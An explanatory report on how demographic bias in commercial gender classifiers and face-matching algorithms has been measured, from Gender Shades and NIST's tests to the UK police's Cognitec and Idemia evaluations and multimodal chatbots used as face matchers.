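Buolamwini and Gebru first checked who appeared in two existing test sets. IJB-A, which NIST released in 2015, was supposed to be geographically diverse, but 79.6% of its 500 people had lighter skin. About 22 people, or 4.4%, were darker-skinned women. In Adience, a benchmark for gender classification, 86.2% of people had lighter skin.

To get a better balance, Buolamwini and Gebru collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries that had many women in parliament and whose populations were mostly dark-skinned or mostly light-skinned. The resulting Pilot Parliaments Benchmark is fairly easy, because most of the people face the camera in good light.

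Gender Shades labelled people by skin type instead of race, because skin colour varies widely within racial categories, which also differ between countries. A dermatologist assigned each person one of the six Fitzpatrick skin types, which doctors use to judge how easily skin burns in the sun. A skin type judged from a photograph can easily be off by one, so the researchers merged types I to III into "lighter" and IV to VI into "darker". They inferred gender from names, appearance and titles such as "Ms".

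### How an overall figure of 88% hid the gap

In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru ran the photographs through services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++). IBM's service labelled 87.9% of the people correctly. The next table shows its errors for each of the four groups, with numbers of people calculated from the published percentages.

| Group | People | Error rate | Wrong labels | Share of all wrong labels |
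|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 271 | 34.7% | 94 | 61% |
| Darker-skinned men | 318 | 12.0% | 38 | 25% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 296 | 7.1% | 21 | 14% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 385 | 0.3% | 1 | under 1% |
| Everyone | 1,270 | 12.1% | 154 | 100% |

Measuring errors by gender or skin type alone would have revealed only part of the problem. IBM's error rate was 20.3% for all women and 22.4% for all darker-skinned people, but 34.7% for darker-skinned women. Overall error rates on the older test sets would have revealed even less. If IBM's error rate in each group had stayed the same, its overall error rate on IJB-A's mix of people would have been about 5%.

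The 34.4-point gap in error rate between the best and worst groups is far too large to be chance, since the margin of error for darker-skinned women is about six points either way. The worst group's error rate is over 100 times the best group's, but that ratio depends on a single mislabelled man, and one more mistake in his group would have halved it.

| Service | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
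|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

All three services did worst on darker-skinned women, and none mislabelled more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Face++ was slightly better on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men, so dark skin alone does not explain its errors. All three mislabelled women as men more often than men as women. A different cut-off between "male" and "female" would have moved some of the errors from women to men, but the companies did not let customers change the cut-off.

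Gender Shades defines its error rate as one minus the positive predictive value. Under that definition, the figure for women would be the share of "female" labels that are wrong. However, the published numbers are consistent only if the figure is the share of women whom the service classified as men. This looks like a mix-up of column names, and it does not affect the conclusions.

### The follow-up audit

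Buolamwini and Gebru sent their results to the three companies in December 2017, about two months before publication. IBM released a new version after 66 days, and Microsoft and Megvii did so after about 190. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on the same photographs in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and the much smaller Kairos.

| Service | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Everyone, 2017 | Everyone, 2018 |
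|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.3% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 10.0% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | not tested | 8.7% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | not tested | 6.6% |

The three companies narrowed the gap while their error rates for lighter-skinned men stayed the same or fell slightly. Amazon and Kairos made no mistakes on lighter-skinned men. These rates exclude faces that a service failed to detect, so they could understate the problem for people whose faces are harder for the software to detect.

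The audit probably hastened the improvements. IBM and Microsoft both referred to it when they announced their new versions, and the largest gains were for the group it had singled out. But nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their rates of improvement are unknown and they make a poor control group. Microsoft, IBM and Megvii might also have updated their products without the audit.

It is clearer that the errors were avoidable, because newer software gave much better results on the same photographs. The photographs must therefore have contained enough information to classify most of the darker-skinned women correctly. It is less certain how well the new versions worked on other pictures. Raji and Buolamwini had not shared the photographs with the companies, but the 2018 paper contained enough detail for a company to rebuild the test set and tune its product to it. Error rates could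 also be much higher on ordinary snapshots than on formal portraits of parliamentarians.

### Gender labels, countries and product versions

The audit used two gender labels because the services did, so it could not measure errors on non-binary people. Buolamwini and Gebru acknowledge that two labels don't represent transgender people adequately. A 2019 study by Scheuerman and colleagues used 2,450 Instagram pictures whose owners had stated their gender in a hashtag. Gendered Innovations reports that average accuracy across four commercial services was 98.3% for women who used the tag "woman", 87.3% for trans women and 70.5% for trans men. It was zero for people who described themselves as agender, genderqueer or non-binary, because the services had no label for them.

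Another objection is that skin type in the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark almost matches continent. Only 3% of the European members had darker skin, and the European photographs tended to be sharper. South Africa is the only country in the set with substantial numbers of both lighter-skinned and darker-skinned members, and its photographs had consistent lighting and good resolution. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore analysed its 437 members separately. Microsoft's classifier mislabelled 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else. IBM's mislabelled 33.1% of the darker-skinned women and at most 5.7% of any other group.

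This is good evidence that poor photographs were not the main cause, but weaker evidence about skin colour itself. The South African subset has only about 27 lighter-skinned women, so an observed error rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of around 10%. Darker-skinned and lighter-skinned South Africans may also differ in facial features and hairstyles, which Buolamwini and Gebru suggest could have contributed to the errors.

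The companies also did not disclose their training data, and they could replace a model at any time. Amazon updated its software in November 2018, after the second test but before its publication, so the published figures no longer described its newest product. Buolamwini replied that some customers keep using old versions, according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*. That is a fair defence of publishing the result, but each figure is still a measurement of one product in one month.

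### Amazon's dispute over confidence

Amazon's main objection concerned the confidence score, a percentage that its Rekognition service gives with each answer. In *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, AWS complained in January 2019 that the researchers had not stated what threshold they used, and said that results at its recommended level were much better. Raji and Buolamwini had counted whichever gender Rekognition rated more likely, regardless of the confidence score.

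The choice of confidence threshold can greatly affect the measured error rate. IBM ran its own version of the test, counting only answers with at least 99% confidence, and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, compared with the 17.0% that Raji and Buolamwini found.

A confidence threshold lowers the error rate partly by excluding people who are difficult to classify. Suppose a service mislabels 17 of 100 women. With a strict threshold, it might classify only 58 of them and get two wrong, an error rate of 3.4%, while the other 42 would get no answer. In the 2017 test, IBM's confidence was close to 100% for lighter-skinned people but ranged from about 75% to 100% for darker-skinned women, so a 99% threshold would probably have excluded many more of the darker-skinned women. An audit that applies a threshold should therefore also report how many people in each group the service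 did not classify.

A company may reasonably want its product tested the way it recommends using it, as Amazon argued, but customers may not follow the recommendation. According to Biometric Update, an Oregon sheriff's office that used Rekognition said it did not set a threshold. However, the office used the product to match faces, so its practice is only indirect evidence of how customers use gender labels.

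AWS also described its own test of gender classification on more than 12,000 images, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups. AWS found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. A test of that size should have revealed an error rate near 31% for African American women, so the November update may well have helped. But Amazon published neither the error rates nor the images, and an ethnic group can include many skin tones.

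### Citing Gender Shades as evidence about face matching

Newspapers and politicians often cited the two audits in arguments about police use of face recognition. ITIF, a US technology policy think tank, objected in its *Note to Press* (2019) that the police identify people by matching faces and don't need software that guesses gender. Amazon made the same point, adding that its features for matching faces and guessing gender used different technology and training data.

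Twenty-six researchers, including deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, defended the audits in an open letter. According to Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition*, they argued that the two kinds of software are related and that bias in one is cause for concern about the other. Buolamwini added that an investigator could use gender labels to narrow a search, so a wrong label could affect whom the search returns.

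The critics are right that the 34.7% error rate measures wrong gender labels, not false matches. A company could fix one without changing the other. The researchers' argument is still a good reason to test face matching by group, which NIST has done on a far larger scale.

### Skin-tone scales

The Fitzpatrick scale distinguishes poorly among darker skin tones. It is also unreliable when annotators apply it to photographs, according to work cited in *FACET* (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023). *FACET* instead uses the Monk Skin Tone Scale, which has ten tones from very light to very dark. Ellis Monk, a sociologist who studies discrimination by skin colour, released the scale in 2022.

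Skin tone is hard to judge even on a scale with more tones, because lighting changes how dark a person looks and annotators' own skin tone can affect what they see. Gustafson and colleagues therefore asked three annotators to choose at least two neighbouring tones for each person and recorded how often each tone was chosen. This preserves the uncertainty, but the resulting groups overlap, with tones 3 and 4 each applying to more than half of the people in their test set.

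Both scales run only from light to dark. In *Beyond Skin Tone* (2023), William Thong, Przemyslaw Joniak and Alice Xiang argue that skin colour needs a second measurement, its hue from red to yellow. They calculate it as an angle:

$$h=\arctan\!\left(\frac{b^*}{a^*}\right)$$

Here $a^*$ and $b^*$ are colour coordinates, with $a^*$ running from green to red and $b^*$ from blue to yellow. Suppose two people have equally light skin, one with $a^*=15$ and $b^*=15$, and the other with $a^*=8$ and $b^*=20$. Their hue angles are 45° and about 68°, so the second person's skin is noticeably yellower. A light-to-dark scale would put both in the same group, so an auditor using it could not discover that a program worked worse for one of them.

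Thong and colleagues measured skin hue as well as skin tone, and found biases in datasets and models that tone alone had not revealed. However, adding hue divides the people in a test into more, smaller groups, and a camera's colour settings can shift the apparent hue of everyone in a picture.

### Benchmarks since Gender Shades

Later test sets differ most in who supplied the labels and whether the people in the pictures agreed to take part.

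| Test set | Size | Main labels | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace (2019) | 108,000 images | Gender, age and race, judged by annotators | None from the people shown |
| Casual Conversations v1 (2021) | 45,186 videos, 3,011 people | Self-reported age and gender; annotated skin type and lighting | Paid participants agreed |
| Casual Conversations v2 (2023) | 26,467 videos, 5,567 people | Also self-reported language, location and disability; two skin-tone scales | Paid participants agreed |
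| FACET (2023) | 32,000 images, 50,000 people | Perceived gender presentation, age group and skin tone; hair, lighting and 52 roles | None from the people shown |
| FHIBE (2025) | 10,318 images, 1,981 people | Self-reported pronouns, age and ancestry; skin type, pose, camera and outlines of body parts | Detailed and revocable |

FairFace, by Kimmo Kärkkäinen and Jungseock Joo, balances seven racial groups in photographs taken mostly from Flickr. OpenAI used 10,000 of its images to test CLIP, a vision-language model, with a list of labels that included "gorilla" and other animals. CLIP gave an animal label to about 14% of the images of Black people and under 8% of those of any other group. A gender classification test like the one in Gender Shades could not have found this error. Gustafson and colleagues chose not to label race in FACET, partly because annotators cannot reliably see it.

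**Casual Conversations**, from Meta, consists of videos of people who agreed to take part, so strangers did not have to guess their age and gender. Researchers used the first version to reveal differences by gender and skin tone in deepfake detectors. All participants in that version were in the United States. The second version has no participants from Africa or Europe, according to *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025).

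**FACET**, also from Meta, tests whether a model can find a person in a picture and recognise roles such as "nurse" and "skateboarder". CLIP recognised dancers 21.7 percentage points more often when annotators perceived them as having more stereotypically female attributes. It recognised gardeners 16.4 points more often when they were perceived as having more stereotypically male attributes.

A standard person detector also did worse on people with darker skin, mainly when it had to locate them precisely. When its box had to overlap closely with the annotators' box, it found 85.0% of people with the lightest Monk skin tone and 80.4% of those with the darkest. With a looser overlap requirement, it found 98.4% and 96.5%, and for many uses finding people matters more than drawing an exact box around them.

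Sony AI built **FHIBE** to show that a varied test set can be collected with proper consent. Its contributors come from 81 countries and areas. They can withdraw their pictures at any time and keep their payment, which for the median contributor was 12 times the local minimum wage. Sony also painted over bystanders who had not agreed to appear. When tested on FHIBE, CLIP gave a gender-neutral label to 69% of people with the pronouns "he/him" but 38% of those with "she/her". Xiang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that CLIP treats men as the default.

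In person detection, models were more accurate for people with darker skin on FHIBE but for people with lighter skin on FACET. Xiang and colleagues looked for an explanation in FHIBE's detailed labels and found that one detector did worse when parts of the body were hidden. Among pictures in which most of the body was visible, its accuracy did not differ significantly by skin tone. This may partly reflect the smaller number of pictures, and it does not establish why FACET gave the opposite result. But it means that a gap between skin tones on one benchmark could come from how people happened to be posed in its pictures.

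Dividing FHIBE's images by age, pronouns, ancestry and skin type produces 1,234 groups, half of which have nine images or fewer. Xiang and colleagues compared only groups with at least ten people when they looked for the best and worst served, so many combinations remain untested. Bringing every group up to 100 images would take roughly 100,000 more. Sony paid its suppliers about $30 for each image it kept, so the additional images alone would cost around $3 million.

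## Tests of face matching by demographic group

Face matching software judges whether photographs show the same person. Phones use it to recognise their owners, and police use it to search for suspects. When the US standards institute NIST tested 189 algorithms in 2019, false matches were often 10 to more than 100 times as common in one demographic group as in another, while rates of missed matches usually differed by a factor of less than three. The gap depends on the algorithm and on how similar the user requires two photographs to be before they count as a match. British police chiefs raised this threshold in 2024 to reduce a known bias, then reversed the change a month later because searches were producing fewer leads.

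### From photographs to a similarity score

An ordinary classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, but face matching software cannot, because its developers do not know whose faces it will be used on. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) describes how the software works. A program finds the face in each picture, and a neural network turns it into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes the face. Another program compares two embeddings and produces a similarity score, which the system checks against its match threshold.

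Developers train the network to give two pictures of the same person a higher score than pictures of two different people. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* explains that this teaches the network a general way to describe faces, which also works on people not in the training pictures.

Each developer chooses its own scale for the scores. Some run from 0 to 1 and others from 300 to 10,000, according to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*. A score of 0.9 is not a 90% probability of a match, and a threshold that suits one version of a product may not suit the next.

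In one-to-one matching, the system compares two pictures, such as a photograph of a traveller and the one in a passport. With a higher threshold, the system wrongly accepts fewer pairs showing different people, which lowers the false match rate (FMR), but wrongly rejects more pairs showing the same person, which raises the false non-match rate (FNMR).

The FMR also depends on which strangers the tester pairs. Grother and colleagues cite a US government study in which pairing people of the same age, sex and race produced about 100 times as many false matches as pairing them at random. An impostor would probably choose a passport whose owner looked similar, so random pairs make a system look safer than it is. NIST's current one-to-one tables use pairs of people of the same sex, age group and region of birth.

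### Searching a database

In one-to-many matching, the system compares one picture, the probe, with a database and returns the most similar faces as candidates. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people who are not in the database that return a candidate above the threshold. The true positive identification rate (TPIR) is the share of searches for people who are in the database that return the right person.

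A large database gives the software more chances to make a false match. If a search consists of $N$ independent comparisons,

$$\mathrm{FPIR}=1-(1-\mathrm{FMR})^N$$

With an FMR of one in a million and a database of 180,000 faces, about 16% of searches for people not in the database return a false candidate. If another group's FMR is ten times as high, the figure is about 83%. The tenfold gap in FMR becomes a fivefold gap in FPIR because a search counts only once, however many false candidates it returns. NIST warns that some search algorithms do not work as a series of separate comparisons, so their FPIR must be measured directly.

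Police investigators sometimes use no threshold. The software then returns a fixed number of candidates, perhaps 50, for every search, and officers decide whether any of them is the right person. Because every search returns candidates, the FPIR is 100% for every group and cannot be used to measure bias. The people on those lists may still come disproportionately from one group.

### Why one threshold gives groups different error rates

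Suppose an algorithm's scores for pairs of strangers average 20 in group A and 30 in group B. Its scores for two pictures of the same person average 80 in group A and 90 in group B. All four sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and the threshold for a match is 60.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for strangers | 20 | 30 |
| Average score for the same person | 80 | 90 |
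| FMR at threshold 60 | 0.003% (1 in 31,600) | 0.13% (1 in 740) |
| FNMR at threshold 60 | 2.3% | 0.13% |

The software separates genuine pairs from pairs of strangers equally well in both groups, yet group B has about 43 times as many false matches and far fewer false non-matches. Raising the threshold to 70 for group B alone would give both groups identical error rates, but a system usually cannot change its threshold according to who is in the picture. Raising it to 70 for everyone would reduce group B's false match rate to 0.003%, but the system would then reject 16% of genuine pairs in group A.

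A face matching algorithm's false match rate (FMR) can differ widely between demographic groups. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, presented results for one algorithm at a threshold meant to give about three false matches per 100,000 comparisons. Among men aged 20 to 35, the FMR was about 1 in 24,000 when both men were born in Poland, 1 in 1,600 when both were born in Vietnam and 1 in 1,550 when both were born in Ghana. When one man was from Poland and the other from Ghana, the FMR was about 1 in 1,000,000 or lower.

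### NIST's 2019 tests

Grother and colleagues tested 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million pictures of 8.49 million people. The pictures were US police mugshots, photographs from visa and immigration applications, and pictures taken at border crossings. Only the mugshots came with a record of race. For the rest, the researchers used country of birth instead and limited the analysis to 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

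On the good-quality application photographs, false positive rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Rates could differ between countries by a factor of 100. Women had two to five times as many false positives as men for most algorithms. Rates were also higher for children and the elderly. On mugshots, American Indians had the highest false positive rates.

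Several algorithms from China had low false positive rates on East Asian faces, in some cases lower than on white faces. This suggests that who appears in the training images strongly affects error rates, and it counts against the idea that some groups' faces are inherently harder to tell apart. The evidence is indirect because NIST tested finished algorithms and did not study the causes of their errors.

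Differences in false negatives between groups were less consistent. On mugshots, false negatives were most common for Asian people and American Indians and least common for Black people. On the lower-quality border pictures, they were more common for people born in Africa and the Caribbean. Grother and colleagues suggest that the low rate for Black people on mugshots might have nothing to do with race, since ageing strongly affects these errors and the time between photographs could differ between groups.

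The choice of algorithm often mattered more than these gaps. False negative rates ranged from below 0.5% to above 10% across algorithms, so a good algorithm could have a lower rate for travellers in the worst-served group than a poor algorithm had for those in the best-served group.

Most search algorithms had false positive gaps like those in one-to-one matching, but a few had none that NIST could detect, including one from the French company Idemia and NEC-3 from the Japanese company NEC. NEC-3 was also, by many measures, the most accurate algorithm NIST had tested. The false positive rates of these few algorithms hardly changed with database size, so the simple formula for $N$ comparisons does not describe them. A search algorithm can therefore be both accurate and fairly even across groups, at least on photographs like NIST's.

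The tests did not include surveillance video or pictures from the internet, and the algorithms were prototypes that developers might not have sold in that form. Grother and colleagues declined to average results over algorithms, and they compare such an average to the average temperature of Montreal and Miami. A user normally buys one algorithm and needs to know how that one performs.

### Current figures and the role of picture quality

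NIST still updates its tests. Singal (2026) reported in September that the leading algorithms had changed but differences between groups persisted (*NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*).

NIST's one-to-one table compares 50 groups, defined by region, age and sex, at a threshold that gives each algorithm an overall FMR of 0.003%. It includes algorithms from the German company Cognitec, whose software the UK police use. Cognitec's highest FMR was for West African women aged 65 and over. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* says that this rate fell from 1.9% for a 2018 algorithm to 0.5% for one from 2024, which is still about 170 times the overall rate.

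For searches, NIST's December 2025 explanation gives an example in which the false positive identification rate (FPIR) was about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women. In another comparison, West African women had about 19 times the Eastern European rate. These ratios partly reflect the size of each group in the database, which held 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. If false matches occur mainly within a group and rise in proportion to its size, the rate per person in the database is roughly 60 times the Eastern European rate for East Asian women and 50 times for West African women, so these two groups are much closer than the raw figures suggest.

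NIST attributes false positives and false negatives largely to different causes. False negatives usually occur because a picture was poor or the person's appearance had changed. Too little light can hide the features of a dark-skinned face, and too much can wash out a pale one. A camera at a fixed height photographs very tall and very short people at an angle. Better photography can therefore reduce both the number of false negatives and the gap in their rates between groups.

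False positives occur even between excellent photographs, because the algorithm gives higher scores to pairs of strangers in some groups than in others, and a better camera would not fix this. One possible reason is that those groups were rare in its training pictures. Grother and colleagues suggest research into more diverse training data and into facial features that distinguish very similar people, such as twins. But Grother's 2026 slides show that extremely low-resolution pictures can also produce false positives.

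### The test of the UK police database

UK police use software to compare pictures of unknown suspects with more than 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The Home Office, the interior ministry, commissioned a test of this software, Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID 5.5. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports the results.

The testers photographed 401 volunteers, who were actors, film extras and police cadets. They used custody-style portraits, ordinary camera pictures, phone pictures taken by someone else, and selfies. The reference database had about 180,000 real custody photographs, with roughly 30,000 each of Asian, Black and white women and men. The testers ran 3,513 searches with the volunteer's portrait in the database and 3,914 with it removed.

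With no threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, or 99.91%. In two others the right person came second, and in the last the software could not process the picture. The software did almost equally well for every group, but differences appeared once the testers applied a threshold.

| Threshold | TPIR, everyone | TPIR, Black | FPIR, everyone | FPIR, white | FPIR, Asian | FPIR, Black |
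|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 86.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 96.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 99.2% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% |

Among Black people, the FPIR at the 0.80 threshold was 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men. At 0.90 there were no false positives, but the software missed the right person in about 8% of searches overall and 13% of searches for Black people. Black men had the lowest TPIR at 0.90, 83.0%, even though they had far fewer false positives than Black women at 0.80.

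Asian volunteers resemble group B in the invented example, since they had more false positives than white volunteers at a threshold of 0.80 and fewer misses at 0.90. Black volunteers had more of both errors than white volunteers, which a simple shift in scores cannot explain. However, the difference in misses between Black and white volunteers is less certain (p = 0.033) and almost disappeared at 0.85.

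At a threshold of 0.80, white women had an FPIR of 0.1%, and the rate for Black women was almost 100 times as high. That ratio is fragile because the 82 white women account for roughly 800 searches, so 0.1% probably represents a single false positive. At 0.75 the rates were 38.5% for Black women and 3.2% for white women, a ratio of 12, and at 0.70 they were 71.6% and 14.9%, a ratio of about five. As the threshold fell, the ratio shrank but the gap grew from about 10 to 57 percentage points. The evidence for a large gap is strong, but the ratio of almost 100 comes from one threshold and may depend on one photograph.

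The figures may also understate how often false positives occur in police work. The real database is about 100 times as large, which gives most algorithms many more chances to find a lookalike. Security camera pictures are usually worse than the volunteers' photographs, and the laboratory notes that picture quality can change the range of scores enough to require a different threshold.

### Who the police search for

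A false positive in a police search mainly affects the person in the database, who may become a suspect. That person usually belongs to the same demographic group as the person in the probe image, so the demographic mix of the people police search for also determines who appears as a false candidate. The laboratory recalculated its results as if each group were searched for in proportion to its share of arrests in England and Wales. The table shows which groups the top false candidates came from.

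| Searches | Black women | Black men | Asian men | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers from six groups, no threshold | 20% | 15% | 19% | 13% |
| Equal numbers from six groups, threshold 0.70 | 37% | 12% | 19% | 4% |
| In proportion to arrests, no threshold | 4% | 10% | 19% | 47% |
| In proportion to arrests, threshold 0.70 | 9% | 16% | 27% | 29% |
| *Share of arrests, for comparison* | *1%* | *9%* | *7%* | *69%* |

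The laboratory concludes that who is in the probe pictures can have a larger effect than algorithmic bias. The table supports this for the total number of people affected. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women's share of false candidates falls from 37% to 9% when the number of searches for each group follows arrest numbers instead of being equal, and white men become the largest group among the false candidates.

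But the last two rows also show how much the algorithm contributes. Black women make up about 1% of the arrests and 9% of the false candidates, while white men make up 69% of the arrests and 29% of the false candidates. Each search for a white man is therefore much less likely to produce a false candidate than a search for a Black woman, but a police force that looked only at the totals could conclude that the software mainly inconveniences white men.

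The calculation assumes that the people police search for have the same demographic mix as the people they arrest, and it uses a database with equal numbers from each group. If women are much rarer in the real database, as the arrest figures suggest, a search would find fewer female lookalikes.

### How police restored the lower threshold

In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey used internal documents to reconstruct how the police responded to these findings. Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the order the following month after forces complained about losing investigative leads.

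The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. In its documents, the council accepts that the higher threshold reduced bias by race, age and gender, but describes a serious loss of effectiveness. Forces said a once useful tactic now gave results of limited benefit. The Home Office and the council would not tell the journalists which threshold the police were using.

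The forces had a legitimate concern, since a stricter threshold also loses correct matches. The 56% and 14% figures do not show how many correct matches were lost, because they count every search that returned someone, whether or not it was the right person. On the laboratory's good photographs, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost the right person in only 7% of searches. The police lost results in three quarters of the searches that had previously returned someone. Either many of those results were false candidates, or the right person often scores much lower on real crime-scene pictures. To decide between these explanations, the police would need to count how many of the lost leads had identified the right person.

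The Home Office's main defence is that trained officers review every result before anyone acts on it. The police also reissued their training and guidance, according to the government's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*. By November 2025 no force had reported a wrongful arrest from these searches, though nobody knows how many people the police had questioned by mistake.

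Human review is a limited safeguard against matching errors. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the software is often more accurate than people and makes its mistakes on difficult pictures, where reviewers are least able to correct them. The Federation counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests linked to face recognition in the United States by March 2026, mostly of Black people. In several of the cases it describes, police also ignored poor picture quality or contrary evidence.

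Cognitec replied that version 5.5 dates from 2020. The current version, 5.9, has a newer matching algorithm, and the company also replaced its face detector between the two versions. Cognitec's falling error rate in NIST's table supports its claim of progress, although the algorithm NIST tested is not the one in version 5.9. The results remain relevant to people in the police database because the police were still using the old version. Grother's slides list the continued use of old algorithms as a separate risk and recommend contracts that allow regular replacement.

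Oversight bodies were mostly critical. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners said that police had deployed the software without adequate safeguards. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, learned of the bias only in late 2025. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called this disappointing, given the regulator's frequent contact with the Home Office and police. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (March 2026) called for every force to test routinely for bias. A government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police* says that ministers had known of the bias since October 2024, and that a police inspectorate inspection due to begin by the end of March 2026 would examine whether it had affected anyone.

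### The replacement and "no statistically significant bias"

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from Idemia, which it expected to start using in 2026 after further tests. It told Wilding and Boffey that the new algorithm "has no statistically significant bias". The claim is based on the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), which repeated the earlier test with the same volunteers.

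The lowest score for a correct match was 3,981, and the highest for a stranger was 3,051. At any threshold between the two, such as 3,500, every search for a person in the database succeeded and no search for an absent person returned anyone, so error rates did not differ between groups.

The laboratory also moved the threshold outside this range to see where errors would appear. The table compares the false positive rates with those of the old algorithm.

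| Algorithm and threshold | Everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitec, 0.80 | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% | 0.4% |
| Idemia, 2,212 | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 3.8% | 0.8% |
| Idemia, 2,010 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 6.3% | 6.6% | 9.1% | 3.6% |

At similar overall error rates, Idemia's false positives are spread much more evenly across groups than the old algorithm's. This is better evidence of improvement than the perfect result because it does not depend on a threshold chosen after the testers had seen the scores. Idemia's misses are less even. At a threshold that finds 90.0% of people overall, its algorithm finds 95.2% of Asian, 89.7% of white and 85.1% of Black people, which is almost the same pattern as the old algorithm's at 0.90. Idemia's threshold in this comparison is far stricter than necessary for these photographs, but blurred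 photographs would lower the scores for correct matches and could produce similar misses at a normal threshold.

The phrase "no statistically significant bias" is accurate for the recommended range but not for every setting. At a setting of 7,727, the laboratory found significant differences in TPIR by sex and ethnicity. At 2,010, it found a significant difference in FPIR by age. The rate was 8.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 2.8% for those over 41. The gap between 3,051 and 3,981 may not exist in police use, because a much larger database could raise the highest score for a stranger and worse pictures could lower the scores for correct matches.

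The old algorithm's results at 0.85 also illustrate a statistical weakness in the phrase. The FPIR was 1.2% for Black women and zero for white people, but the laboratory judged the variation between groups too small to be statistically significant. Sixty Black women took part, with about ten pictures each, so 1.2% is roughly seven false positives. These could all have come from one or two women who resembled someone in the database. The test could not confirm a gap, nor did it give good reason to rule one out.

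The laboratory still counts a system as equitable if the variation between groups is not statistically significant, which is easier to achieve in a small test. Even Idemia's perfect score is not conclusive. If 5% of Black women had a lookalike who would trigger a false positive in a database of this size, a test with 60 Black women would still have about a one in 20 chance of finding none. Ruling out smaller gaps would take several hundred people from each group.

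### General-purpose models as face matchers

Chatbots that accept images can compare faces, although their developers did not design them for it. The March 2026 study *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* tested nine small open models, including FaceLLM-8B, which its developers had adapted for faces. The researchers showed each model two pictures, asked it to rate from 0 to 100 how likely they were to show the same person, and used that number as the similarity score. They dropped one model because it gave only two different answers.

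The accuracy measure is the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the false match rate (FMR) equals the false non-match rate (FNMR). Random guessing gives 50%. The next table shows results for four models on Racial Faces in-the-Wild, a test set with 6,000 pairs of pictures from each of four ethnic groups. The last column gives the Gini coefficient of the groups' false match rates at one shared threshold, where 0 means the rates are equal.

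| Model | Equal error rate, everyone | Best group | Worst group | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceLLM-8B | 29.5% | 21.2% | 35.3% | 0.293 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 34.4% | 24.4% | 39.6% | 0.176 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 43.1% | 38.1% | 49.0% | 0.131 |
| Ovis1.5 | 49.2% | 45.1% | 52.8% | 0.020 |

Ovis1.5 has by far the best Gini coefficient of the four models, but it performs close to chance. A model that cannot tell faces apart has about the same error rate for every group, so its Gini coefficient is close to zero. FaceLLM-8B has the worst Gini coefficient, yet its equal error rate for its worst-served group is lower than Ovis1.5's for its best-served group.

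FaceLLM-8B's inequality is still a defect. The published gap and ratio imply that, at the shared threshold, the model wrongly matched about 13% of strangers in one group and 60% in another. The African group had the highest equal error rate for all eight models on this test set. On another test set, IJB-C, white people had the highest rate for five of the eight, which is a reason not to assume that chatbots share the biases of dedicated face matchers. The models did much better on IJB-C, probably because they could average their answers over many pictures of each person.

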